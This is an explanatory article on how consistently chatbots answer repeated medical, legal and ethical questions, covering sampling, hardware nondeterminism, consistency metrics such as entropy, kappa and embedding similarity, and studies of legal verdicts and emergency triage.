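# How consistent is chatbot advice? Studies of repeated medical, legal and moral questions

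## Why a chatbot can give two answers to one question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that are trained on a very large body of writing and compose text piece by piece. People ask them about symptoms, contracts and family quarrels, and the advice can change when the same question is asked again. Since December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, researchers have put the same questions to chatbots many times and counted the changes in the answers. In these studies, a run is one reply to one question in a fresh session, a new conversation in which the chatbot cannot see earlier questions or answers.

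Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models which side should win a dispute over a Colorado law, 20 times each in exactly the same words. Under the law, the state had stopped releasing the names and addresses of people facing traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who planned to send them advertising. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme, who had used the records for that purpose, challenged the law on free-speech grounds. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose one side in 12 runs and the other in 8. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 split 11 to 9 and Google's Gemini 1.5 split 10 to 10. The answers differed because the runs reached different conclusions on one legal test, under which the law fails if its restriction goes further than the state's interest requires.

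### How a model picks its words

A language model builds an answer in small steps. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The token joins the text. The model then computes new scores from the question plus everything written so far, and the loop repeats until the answer is complete. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, write the conversion from scores to probabilities as

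p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T)

where z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters each choice.

Suppose an answer to the Colorado question has reached the words "The restriction is", the next word can only be "narrow" or "broad", and "narrow" scores 0.4 higher. The software then picks "narrow" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

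The choice of one word changes the probabilities of the words after it. Once the model has written "The restriction is narrow", sentences that favour the state become more probable, while "broad" makes them less probable. One early word can therefore reverse the verdict, even when the reasoning that follows is orderly. A legal expert who compared opposing answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because they gave the arguments different weights.

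The random draws come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same series of draws. A researcher who wants identical answers will therefore set the temperature to zero and fix the seed wherever the provider allows it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature to zero for all three models and also fixed GPT-4o's seed, but they still got conflicting answers to the Colorado question.

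### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Other studies also found that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the exact prompt at temperature zero gave different output about a quarter of the time with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and less than a tenth of the time with Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) found no combination of temperature and seed that made every model they tested give the same output each time, although the one model they ran on their own machine did. Anthropic warns users in its documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

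The explanation starts with rounding. A computer stores the numbers inside a model as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. An addition can therefore lose the last few digits, and the loss depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding a second 4 gives 1000 again. If the two 4s are added first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

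A model's scores come out of an enormous number of such sums. A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The same question can share its batch with many others at a busy hour and with few at night, and its scores then differ slightly in the last digits. The person asking cannot see or control the batch size. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this is the main cause of the variation. The common explanation had been that graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, finish them in an unpredictable order. But when they multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, they got exactly the same result every time.

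Such tiny differences usually don't change which token the model picks, because one token is far more probable than the rest. They can change it when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities directly and found that models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive to it. Short answers are also less affected, because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

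Thinking Machines Lab traced one such near-tie. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference was harmless here. When the company substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

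Hardware can also change the answer, since a provider may send two identical requests to different machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version could all change a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A small rounding difference early in that reasoning can change what follows.

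### A test on current models

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a stated requirement, answering Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine. Suzuki reached each model through two routes, such as the maker's own API (the interface through which programs send requests) and a cloud company's, for a total of 14 combinations. Each combination received the same 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days. All 14 gave different outputs for at least one repeated request, and 12 changed at least one verdict.

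One requirement was that a study use at least two meters and take at least 10 measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, citing precision studies that used ten meters. In the next run on the same day, it answered "Not satisfied", citing other studies in the same document that took too few measurements. In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine".

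Most of these models did not run at temperature zero, because their makers no longer offer it. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected the setting, and the four Google ones accept it but ignore it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models tested on a graduate economics exam, also reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return an error when a request includes a temperature, and that DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores it. Random sampling may therefore explain much of the variation that Suzuki saw, but it cannot explain all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature zero, and through Anthropic's own API it still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 requests.

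To isolate the effect of batching, Suzuki also ran Google's downloadable Gemma 4 model on a single server, with eight senders submitting requests at once. When the order of additions was fixed, all 350 outputs were identical. When it was not fixed and everything else stayed the same, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict varied on 5. Suzuki's employer sells a system built on this kind of repeatable processing, so the wider argument calls for some care, but this comparison is well controlled.

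Even where temperature zero works perfectly, it hides from researchers how close the model's choice was. In the "narrow" and "broad" example, it turns a 60–40 preference into the same word every time. *GYROval* quotes a related warning from the statistician Evan Miller, who argues that lowering the temperature may only move the variation elsewhere or bias the result.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

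Writers use the word "inconsistent" for at least four different findings. The narrowest, shown by the Colorado case, is a difference between identical runs, where nothing has changed that the person asking could notice. A second is a difference between wordings, where the facts stay the same but the phrasing, order or framing of the question changes. The model then receives different text, so its probabilities differ from the first token onwards, and even a model that always answers identical text the same way could give two answers.

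Differences between access routes are easier to overlook. People speak of asking "ChatGPT" or "Claude", but the same model can be available through an API, a cloud company's service and a consumer app. An app may add its maker's instructions to the question and, if memory is on, details from the user's earlier conversations. Routes can differ even without such additions. When Suzuki sent identical requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, the text of the answers varied on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's API and on 2 of 70 through Amazon's cloud service. The verdict changed on 4 requests through Anthropic's API and none through Amazon's service, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

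Lastly, two models may disagree with each other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 named the same winner 79% of the time on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 500 legal questions. This figure doesn't measure how consistent each model is with itself, because two models could each give the same answer in every run and still disagree with each other on a fifth of the questions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines two terms that partly describe this inconsistency in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility is the same closeness under "different, pre-specified conditions". The FDA had in mind devices that take readings from a patient's body, where repeatability concerns the same operator using the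 same device and reproducibility concerns different operators and devices.

Researchers have since applied the terms to language models, but not always with the same meaning. Shyr and colleagues use reproducibility to mean agreement across five prompts that ask for different styles of diagnostic reasoning. Suzuki uses it to mean agreement across days, machines and the order of requests. A reproducibility score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which conditions the researchers changed. Verdicts can differ even when only the day changes. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, so a one-day study would have found perfect agreement, but the verdict changed on the second day for one or two requests, depending on the route.

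### Consistency, accuracy and confidence

A repeatability study does not check whether the answers are right. The FDA says its version does not measure the clinical reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. A chatbot that recommends the same wrong dose in all 100 runs is perfectly consistent. Shyr and colleagues found that neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy in medical cases.

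Runs can also differ even when all of them are correct. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that DeepSeek's R1 model, given the same problem twice, reached the same correct value through differently worded derivations. Much of the variation at temperature zero is similarly harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), 50 runs of a programming task with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced between 6 and 21 different files, depending on the layout of the task, but within each layout all versions scored the same on the content the study checked. The meaning of a count of differing answers therefore depends on whether the researchers compared wording or verdicts.

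Stated confidence is a third property. It concerns how sure a single answer sounds, or how much confidence the model reports when asked, whereas consistency concerns how much answers vary over many runs. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged the glucose meters twice, one run stated flatly that the studies met the minimum and the other that they fell short. Neither chose Cannot determine, which was available. A person who saw only one verdict could not have told from it that the other run disagreed.

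### Two kinds of question

Disagreement between runs means different things depending on whether the question has a known answer. If it does, at least one run must be wrong. The five verdicts on the glucose meters split 3–1–1 across three labels, and only one label can be correct, so at least two runs were wrong. Agreement would prove much less, because all five runs could have given the same wrong label.

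Judgement questions, on which competent professionals disagree, have no such answer to check against. The Colorado case is an example, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew all 500 of their questions from appeals in which a judge had dissented. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 447 of those questions, yet it sided with the court only 52.9% of the time overall. That would be a poor score on a licensing exam with two options per question, but it is hard to call it failure here, because at least one judge had sided with the losing party in each case. A model that splits 11 to 9 on such a case may reflect the state of the law better than one that names the same winner every time without mentioning that the point is open.

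The variation can still harm the people who ask. Two clients with identical facts could receive opposite advice, and neither would know that chance had decided it. Courts do not let judges decide cases by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a hard child-custody matter by tossing a coin. Deciding by coin toss is objectionable even when either outcome would have been defensible.

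## How the studies measure consistency

The measured rate at which a chatbot's answers change depends on whether researchers compare verdicts, cited evidence or wording. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 70 requests five times each in one day. Its verdict changed on 11 requests (16%), the passages it cited changed on 23 (33%), and its wording changed on all 70.

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) measures consistency separately for the raw text and for the answer extracted from it. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" differ as raw text but match as extracted answers.

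Studies of advice mostly compare verdicts, which is easiest when models choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 dilemmas three times each and asked for a yes or a no. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme let the models reason at length about legal questions, then sent a second request asking which party should win. Some replies fit neither approach, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to answer one of the ethics dilemmas in all three runs. Mitsuyama and colleagues treated these refusals as missing answers, so the model's consistency score leaves them out even though they were consistent.

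### One question, 20 runs

An example from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme illustrates both their measure and those used in the other studies. A chatbot answers the same legal question 20 times, saying that party 2 should win in 14 runs and that party 1 should win in 6.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 14 / 20 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement | (91 + 15) / 190 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) | 0.88 bits |
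| Unanimity | Do all 20 runs agree? | No, so the question is unstable |

The modal share is the proportion of runs that give the most common answer. With two possible answers, it ranges from 0.50 to 1, so a share of 0.70 is closer to the minimum than to the maximum.

Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of runs that reach the same verdict. Twenty runs form 190 pairs. The 14 runs for party 2 form 91 agreeing pairs and the 6 for party 1 form 15, so 106 of the 190 pairs agree, or 56%. This is the chance that two people given different runs at random would get the same verdict.

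Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the options:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of runs that gave answer i. It is zero when every run agrees and reaches 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The maximum rises with the number of options. Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, repeated dietitian exam questions with five options, for which the maximum is 2.32 bits. An entropy of 0.88 is close to the maximum for a choice between two parties but well under half of it for such an exam question. Researchers also use entropy to predict which verdicts will reverse when they reword a question.

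The strictest test requires every run to give the same answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a question unstable if even one of the 20 runs gives a different answer, so a 19–1 split counts the same as a 10–10 split. The unanimous share is the proportion of questions in a set that get the same answer on every run.

Studies use different names for these measures. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call the modal share "stability", while *DFAH-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on financial tasks, calls it "decision agreement". Mitsuyama and colleagues use "stability" for the unanimous share. If a chatbot gives the same answer every time on 90 of 100 questions and splits 14 to 6 on the other ten, its stability could be reported as 97% (the average modal share) or 90% (the unanimous share).

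*Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a "modal agreement rate", the share of cases in which at least two of three runs agree. For a yes-or-no question, this rate is always 100%, because at least two of three answers must match when there are only two options.

Some studies compare every later run with the first one, so the result depends on which answer came first. In the 14-to-6 example, 6 of the 19 later runs (32%) differ if the first run named party 2, but 14 of the 19 (74%) differ if it named party 1. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*. They asked four chatbots to choose among five treatment options for 107 patients with cancers such as those of the pancreas and bile ducts,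 and submitted each case four times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's later answers differed from its first in 28.0% of comparisons, against 22.7% for GPT-5.2. When they compared all pairs of runs, the two models were almost level, at 74.0% and 74.5% agreement.

Claude's first answers seem to have been unusual. They matched the hospital specialist team's decision in 48.6% of cases, while its most common answers matched in 66.3% (excluding nine cases with no single most common answer). The first figure is closer to what a doctor who asks once would see, and the second describes the model's general tendency.

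### How the number of runs changes the result

If a chatbot changes its verdict only occasionally, a short test can easily miss it. Suppose it gives the minority answer with probability p in each run. All n runs agree only if every run gives the minority answer, which has probability p^n, or every run gives the majority answer, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that n runs expose the disagreement is therefore

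1 − (p^n + (1 − p)^n)

| Runs | Minority answer 1% of the time | 10% of the time | 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | over 99% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

A model that gave the minority answer 10% of the time on every question would be unanimous on about 73% of questions in a three-run study and 12% in a 20-run study. Percentages from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89% of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer in all three runs on 85% of Mitsuyama and colleagues' dilemmas. Claude's result is similar even though it had many more runs in which an answer could differ. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* includes the number of runs in the name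 of its measure, "total agreement rate@N", which helps prevent this confusion.

The same pattern appears in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, which used a GPT model to predict students' results on a screening test. With ten runs per student, 23.6% of 2,258 cases had at least one conflicting answer. With five runs at the same temperature, 16.5% of a representative subset of 400 did. More runs are expected to produce more conflicts, but the two groups of students were not identical, so the number of runs may not explain the whole gap.

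A chatbot can give 20 identical answers in a row and still be inconsistent. If it departs from its usual answer 14% of the time, it still has about a 5% chance of giving 20 identical answers in a row, and about a 64% chance of giving three.

A small number of runs also inflates the modal share. If a chatbot is equally likely to give either of two answers, the average modal share is 0.75 with three runs, which can only split 3–0 or 2–1, and 0.59 with 20 runs. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias. If the chatbot gives one of the two answers with probability p, the expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)² for any number of runs, and more runs only make the estimate less noisy. For a minority answer given 10% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.82. Suzuki instead reports the probability that two runs differ. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was 8%, about half the share of requests on which any of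 the five runs disagreed.

These calculations assume that p is constant and that the runs are independent. That assumption fails for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose verdicts in Suzuki's test changed between days but not within a day.

### Fleiss kappa and agreement by chance

Runs can also agree by chance. If a chatbot answers yes to 90% of all questions, two answers picked at random from different questions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Fleiss kappa subtracts this expected agreement. Researchers normally use it for several people who sort the same items into categories. *Consistency–accuracy correlation in hard-prompted LLMs for entity and relation extraction* is one of the studies that treat repeated runs as if they were different people. The formula is

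κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the average pairwise agreement over all questions and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find P_e, the researcher takes each answer's share of all the runs in the study, squares it and adds up the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose 90% of pairs agree. If half of all answers are yes and half are no, P_e is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If 90% of the answers are yes, P_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, even though the chatbot contradicts itself just as often.

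Mitsuyama and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1 are close to the first calculation. The model gave the same answer in all three runs on 51 of the 60 dilemmas and split 2–1 on the other nine. Each unanimous dilemma has three agreeing pairs of answers and each split dilemma has one, so 162 of 180 pairs agreed, or 90%. The model said yes in 44% of its runs, which gives a kappa of 0.80. The same answers can therefore be reported as 85% of dilemmas unanimous, 90% of pairs agreeing or a kappa of 0.80.

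Kappa can also reverse a ranking. In the cancer study, GPT-5.2 had slightly higher pairwise agreement than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower kappa (0.535 against 0.572). Solving the kappa formula for expected agreement gives about 45% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Claude. GPT-5.2 concentrated its recommendations on fewer treatments, so more of its agreement could have been due to chance.

When nearly all answers are the same, kappa can become almost meaningless. Zhang and colleagues had two models turn written ultrasound findings into structured reports, and three senior radiologists graded how complete the reports were. All three runs received the same grade in 81.4% of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2% for GPT-4, yet weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.138 and −0.005. Almost every report had received the top grade, so chance alone would have produced almost as much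 agreement. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of chest X-rays, two models had a kappa of 0.00 for one type of heart catheter because they consistently reported it as absent. If every run gives the same answer to every question, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Zhang and colleagues argue that raw agreement is the more meaningful figure in such cases. It usually is for a person with one question, who wants to know how likely the answer is to change. But raw agreement can be misleadingly high for a chatbot that gives everyone the same advice. A chatbot that told every patient to see a doctor would have perfect raw agreement without distinguishing an emergency from a cold. Kappa is useful for spotting this if the study also reports how common each answer was.

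Kappa is not useful for a single question. The formula gives −0.05 for the 14-to-6 example alone, and for any other split of 20 runs, because it calculates chance agreement from the same answers being tested.

### A method from manufacturing

Factories face a similar problem when they check a measuring instrument, or gauge. If readings of a batch of bolts vary, the bolts may differ, the gauge may be unreliable or the workers may use it differently. A gauge repeatability-and-reproducibility study separates these causes by having several workers measure the same parts several times. In a common design, three workers each measure the same ten parts twice.

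In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-4. The parts were 391 written descriptions of simulated casualties, and the workers were nine prompts by different doctors, each asking the model to assign a triage colour. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 35,190 requests. They then converted the colours to numbers in order of priority, from 1 for red (immediate treatment) to 4 for black (not expected to survive).

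The analysis uses ranges, the highest number minus the lowest. If ten runs of one prompt on one patient include both red and yellow, the range is 1. The average range over all combinations of prompt and patient gives repeatability, the variation from asking again in the same words. A similar calculation across prompts gives reproducibility, the variation from asking in different words. Franc and colleagues combine the two figures by adding their squares and taking the square root. Unlike the modal share or entropy, a range reflects distance, so a change from red to black counts for more than a change from red to yellow.

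The final step divides each source of variation by the total, which includes real differences between the patients, so the result is easy to misread. Repetition accounted for only 14% of the variation, even though the ten runs were unanimous for just 49.3% of the combinations. Its share was small because the casualties ranged from the walking wounded to the dying, and these differences made up most of the total. The same variation between runs would have made up a larger share in a group of similar patients.

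Published guidelines accept a gauge for general use if repetition and operators together account for less than 10% of the variation, and reject it above 30%. Engineers normally apply these limits to unsquared variation. The percentages for GPT-4, including the roughly 4% added by different prompts, appear to be shares of squared variation, since only squared variation adds up to 100% in this way. On the unsquared scale, the combined figure is about 43%, which is above the 30% limit. Without this conversion, GPT-4 would seem to fall between the two limits.

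### Measures for free text

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice get several paragraphs rather than a yes or a colour. To compare such answers automatically, many researchers use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts about similar things similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b point in the same direction:

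cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of vector a. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The advantage of cosine similarity is that it changes little when an answer is reworded but keeps its meaning. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, GPT-4o's repeated answers had average similarities of 0.949 to 0.958. When the researchers compared the original answers with later runs, one measure of shared words was only 0.55, but the cosine similarity was still above 0.92.

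Answers can have a high similarity and still give different advice. In *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 20 exercise programmes for each of six fictional people. For one of them, a healthy 30-year-old man who wanted to build muscle, the 190 pairs of programmes had an average similarity of 0.879. Yet 14 of the programmes prescribed moderate weights for the first month and 6 prescribed heavy ones, the same split as in the legal example. Another AI model sorted the programmes into these categories, so some of the differences may be its errors. For a man recovering from colon cancer surgery, the average similarity was higher, at 0.939, but 4 of the 20 programmes did not make clear how intense the strength exercises should be.

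#### Opposite statements can score as similar

Embedding models can give a statement and its opposite a high similarity score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase scores between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation scores between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of them scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

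That sentence is a hard case. Across many sentence pairs that people had judged almost identical in meaning, the models rated the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs judged only roughly equivalent, they did so about half the time.

Embedding similarity can also miss contradictions in medical text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that embeddings may give high similarity to "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour", even though the study used an embedding model chosen for its handling of medical terms. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model tested gave sentences that contradicted each other through negation or opposite terms a higher average similarity score than pairs that experts had rated highly similar, but the sample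 was too small for a meaningful significance test.

Cosine similarity is probably even less sensitive to negation in longer texts, because one "not" is a smaller part of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ by two unimportant words. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated. These tests used single sentences, but two long legal opinions that describe the same facts and differ only in the last line would presumably score high as well. Cosine similarity can show that two answers are about the same thing, but it is a poor way to check whether they give the same advice.

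#### Entailment and semantic entropy

Entailment is a better test for contradictions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers use a language model trained to detect entailment and test each pair of answers in both directions, because "take 200 mg of ibuprofen" entails "take a painkiller" but not the other way around.

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on advice about digital security. The researchers put 270 questions from real chatbot users to five models, ten times each. AI judges picked out the sentences in each answer that were relevant to a checklist of points a good answer should cover. An entailment model then compared those sentences across all 45 pairs of the ten runs. On 50 pairs that the researchers also inspected by hand, entailment matched their judgement better than two methods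 based on embeddings did.

One question was whether HTTPS, the secure version of the web's transfer protocol, makes a site safe. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 answered that HTTPS guarantees that the connection is encrypted and the domain is genuine. In another, it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality.

Kim and colleagues count a question as consistently answered if its average entailment score is above 0.5. By this standard, the models were consistent on 90% to 97% of questions. The threshold is lenient. If every agreeing pair scored 1 and every contradictory pair scored 0, a 7-to-3 split would average 0.53 and pass. The 14-to-6 legal question, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call unstable, would also pass, with 0.56. The most consistent model, Llama 4, also had the lowest average quality.

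Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The researcher collects several answers, groups those that entail each other and calculates the entropy of the groups instead of the individual texts. The original version weights answers by the probability the chatbot gave them, and a simpler version counts them. The score depends on how finely the entailment model separates meanings. If 20 differently worded legal opinions fall into groups of 14 and 6, the simpler version gives 0.88 bits, as before. If the entailment model splits the smaller group into four opinions that party 1 should win outright and two that it should win in part, the score rises to 1.16 bits.

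#### Comparing lists

Some advice takes the form of a list, such as possible diagnoses or tests to order. Jaccard overlap divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of distinct items across both lists. If one run suggests a blood count, an ECG and a chest X-ray and another suggests a blood count, an ECG and an MRI scan, they share two of four distinct items, so the overlap is 0.5. The measure ignores order, so moving the most likely diagnosis to the bottom of a list would not change the result.

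The same formula can also compare a model's list with a correct one. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of gene selection, found that some models returned nearly identical lists in every run, but those lists contained none of the genes selected by a standard statistical program. In some cases the list was consistently empty.

*Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists that AI search services produce, points out that varying lists may each contain valid options. Comparing lists also requires deciding whether two names refer to the same item. In that study a language model did this, and two people who checked 180 runs found errors affecting the full list in 1.1% of them. Such errors make runs look less alike if they separate two names for one item, and more alike if they merge different items.

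### The framework of Shyr and colleagues

Shyr and colleagues built the most elaborate set of measures for free text and tested it on medical diagnosis. They use two scores for repeatability and two for reproducibility across five prompts. Each pair consists of a "semantic" score based on embeddings and an "internal" score based on the probabilities from which the model draws its words.

| Score | Formula |
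|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | (1 + average cosine similarity of all pairs of runs) / 2 |
| Internal repeatability | 1 − (average token entropy) / log₂ k |
| Semantic reproducibility | (1 + average cosine similarity of all pairs of prompts) / 2 |
| Internal reproducibility | 1 − (average difference in token entropy between prompts) / log₂ k |

Token entropy applies the entropy formula to each word choice. It is near zero if the model is almost certain of the next token and high if many tokens are about equally probable. The researchers calculate it from only the 30 most probable tokens at each step and average it over the whole answer. The internal scores are meant to capture differences that the answers may not show. For example, two runs may both say "meningitis" even though the model was nearly certain in one and had spread its probability over several diagnoses in the other. For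 semantic reproducibility, the researchers first average the embeddings of all runs with the same prompt, then compare the five averages.

One study used 518 questions based on the US medical licensing exam and the cases of 90 real patients from a network for undiagnosed diseases. The exam questions describe fairly typical illnesses, but many of the real patients had already seen specialists without getting a diagnosis. Three models, ChatGPT-4, the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini and Meta's very small Llama 3.2-1B, answered each case 100 times with each of five prompts at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 912,000 answers. The prompts gave different instructions, such as to work from the biology of the disease or to update probabilities as evidence came in.

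ChatGPT-4 had higher semantic repeatability with the prompt about updating probabilities, on both sets of cases. Llama had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets, although it was by far the smallest model. Shyr and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity may stop it from adapting too closely to each prompt. A model that writes much the same generic text whatever the prompt would also score well on reproducibility. Scores varied less between prompts on the rare-disease cases, which Shyr and colleagues suggest is because complex cases leave a model less room to vary, but similar scores can still be low.

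The formulas have some weaknesses as measures of advice. The semantic scores have the same problem with opposite statements, and rescaling makes it harder to see because a cosine similarity of 0.88 becomes 0.94. Before calculating the scores, the researchers removed common filler words such as "an" and "the". Many standard lists of such words include "no" and "not", so using one would delete the word that reverses a finding. Internal reproducibility compares only how uncertain the model was under each prompt. The score would be perfect even if the model were equally certain of meningitis with one prompt and of migraine with another.

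The finding that consistency did not correlate with accuracy comes only from ChatGPT-4's answers to the exam questions, not from all 912,000 answers. The accuracy ratings came from an earlier study in which doctors had reviewed that model's answers. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. With the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning from symptoms and test results, internal repeatability was higher for correctly diagnosed cases (p < 0.001). None of the four scores measures how often the diagnosis itself changed, so the test can't show whether a diagnosis that stays the same over 100 runs is more likely to be right.

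## Identical medical questions repeated

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, suits a repetition study because every answer is a level on a fixed scale and experts can prepare an answer key. In an early test, five emergency physicians wrote six prompts that asked ChatGPT to place patients on the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. A script combined each prompt with each of 61 written emergency-department cases and submitted every combination 30 times, producing 10,980 answers. Franc, who led this test, identifies the model as ChatGPT 3.5 in a later paper with colleagues.

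Repeating the same prompt accounted for 21% of the variation in the triage levels, and switching between prompts accounted for 4%. If these are shares of variance, as they appear to be in the later disaster study, their total of 25% corresponds to 50% when measured in standard deviations, well above the 30% at which engineers reject a measuring instrument. ChatGPT chose the correct level in 47.5% of answers, overstated the urgency in 38.7% and understated it in 13.7%. More detailed prompts made the answers more alike but hardly more accurate.

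The disaster study used GPT-4 in September 2023. Repetition accounted for a smaller share of the variation there (14%), but this doesn't show that GPT-4 was more consistent than its predecessor, because the patients and the scale were different. Only 27 of the 391 casualties received the same colour in all 90 runs (ten runs of each of nine prompts). For 99 of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and casualty, the ten runs included both red ("treat immediately") and black ("not expected to survive").

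GPT-4 chose the same colour as the experts in 63.9% of its answers. Most errors overstated the urgency, but 19.1% of the answers about casualties who needed immediate treatment gave them a lower priority. The most consistent prompt was among the least accurate. Its ten runs differed by an average of 0.36 steps on the four-colour scale, and 54.4% of its answers were correct. Answers to another prompt varied slightly more (0.46 steps), but 71.8% of them were correct. The least consistent prompt (1.27 steps) was also the least accurate, at 46.7%.

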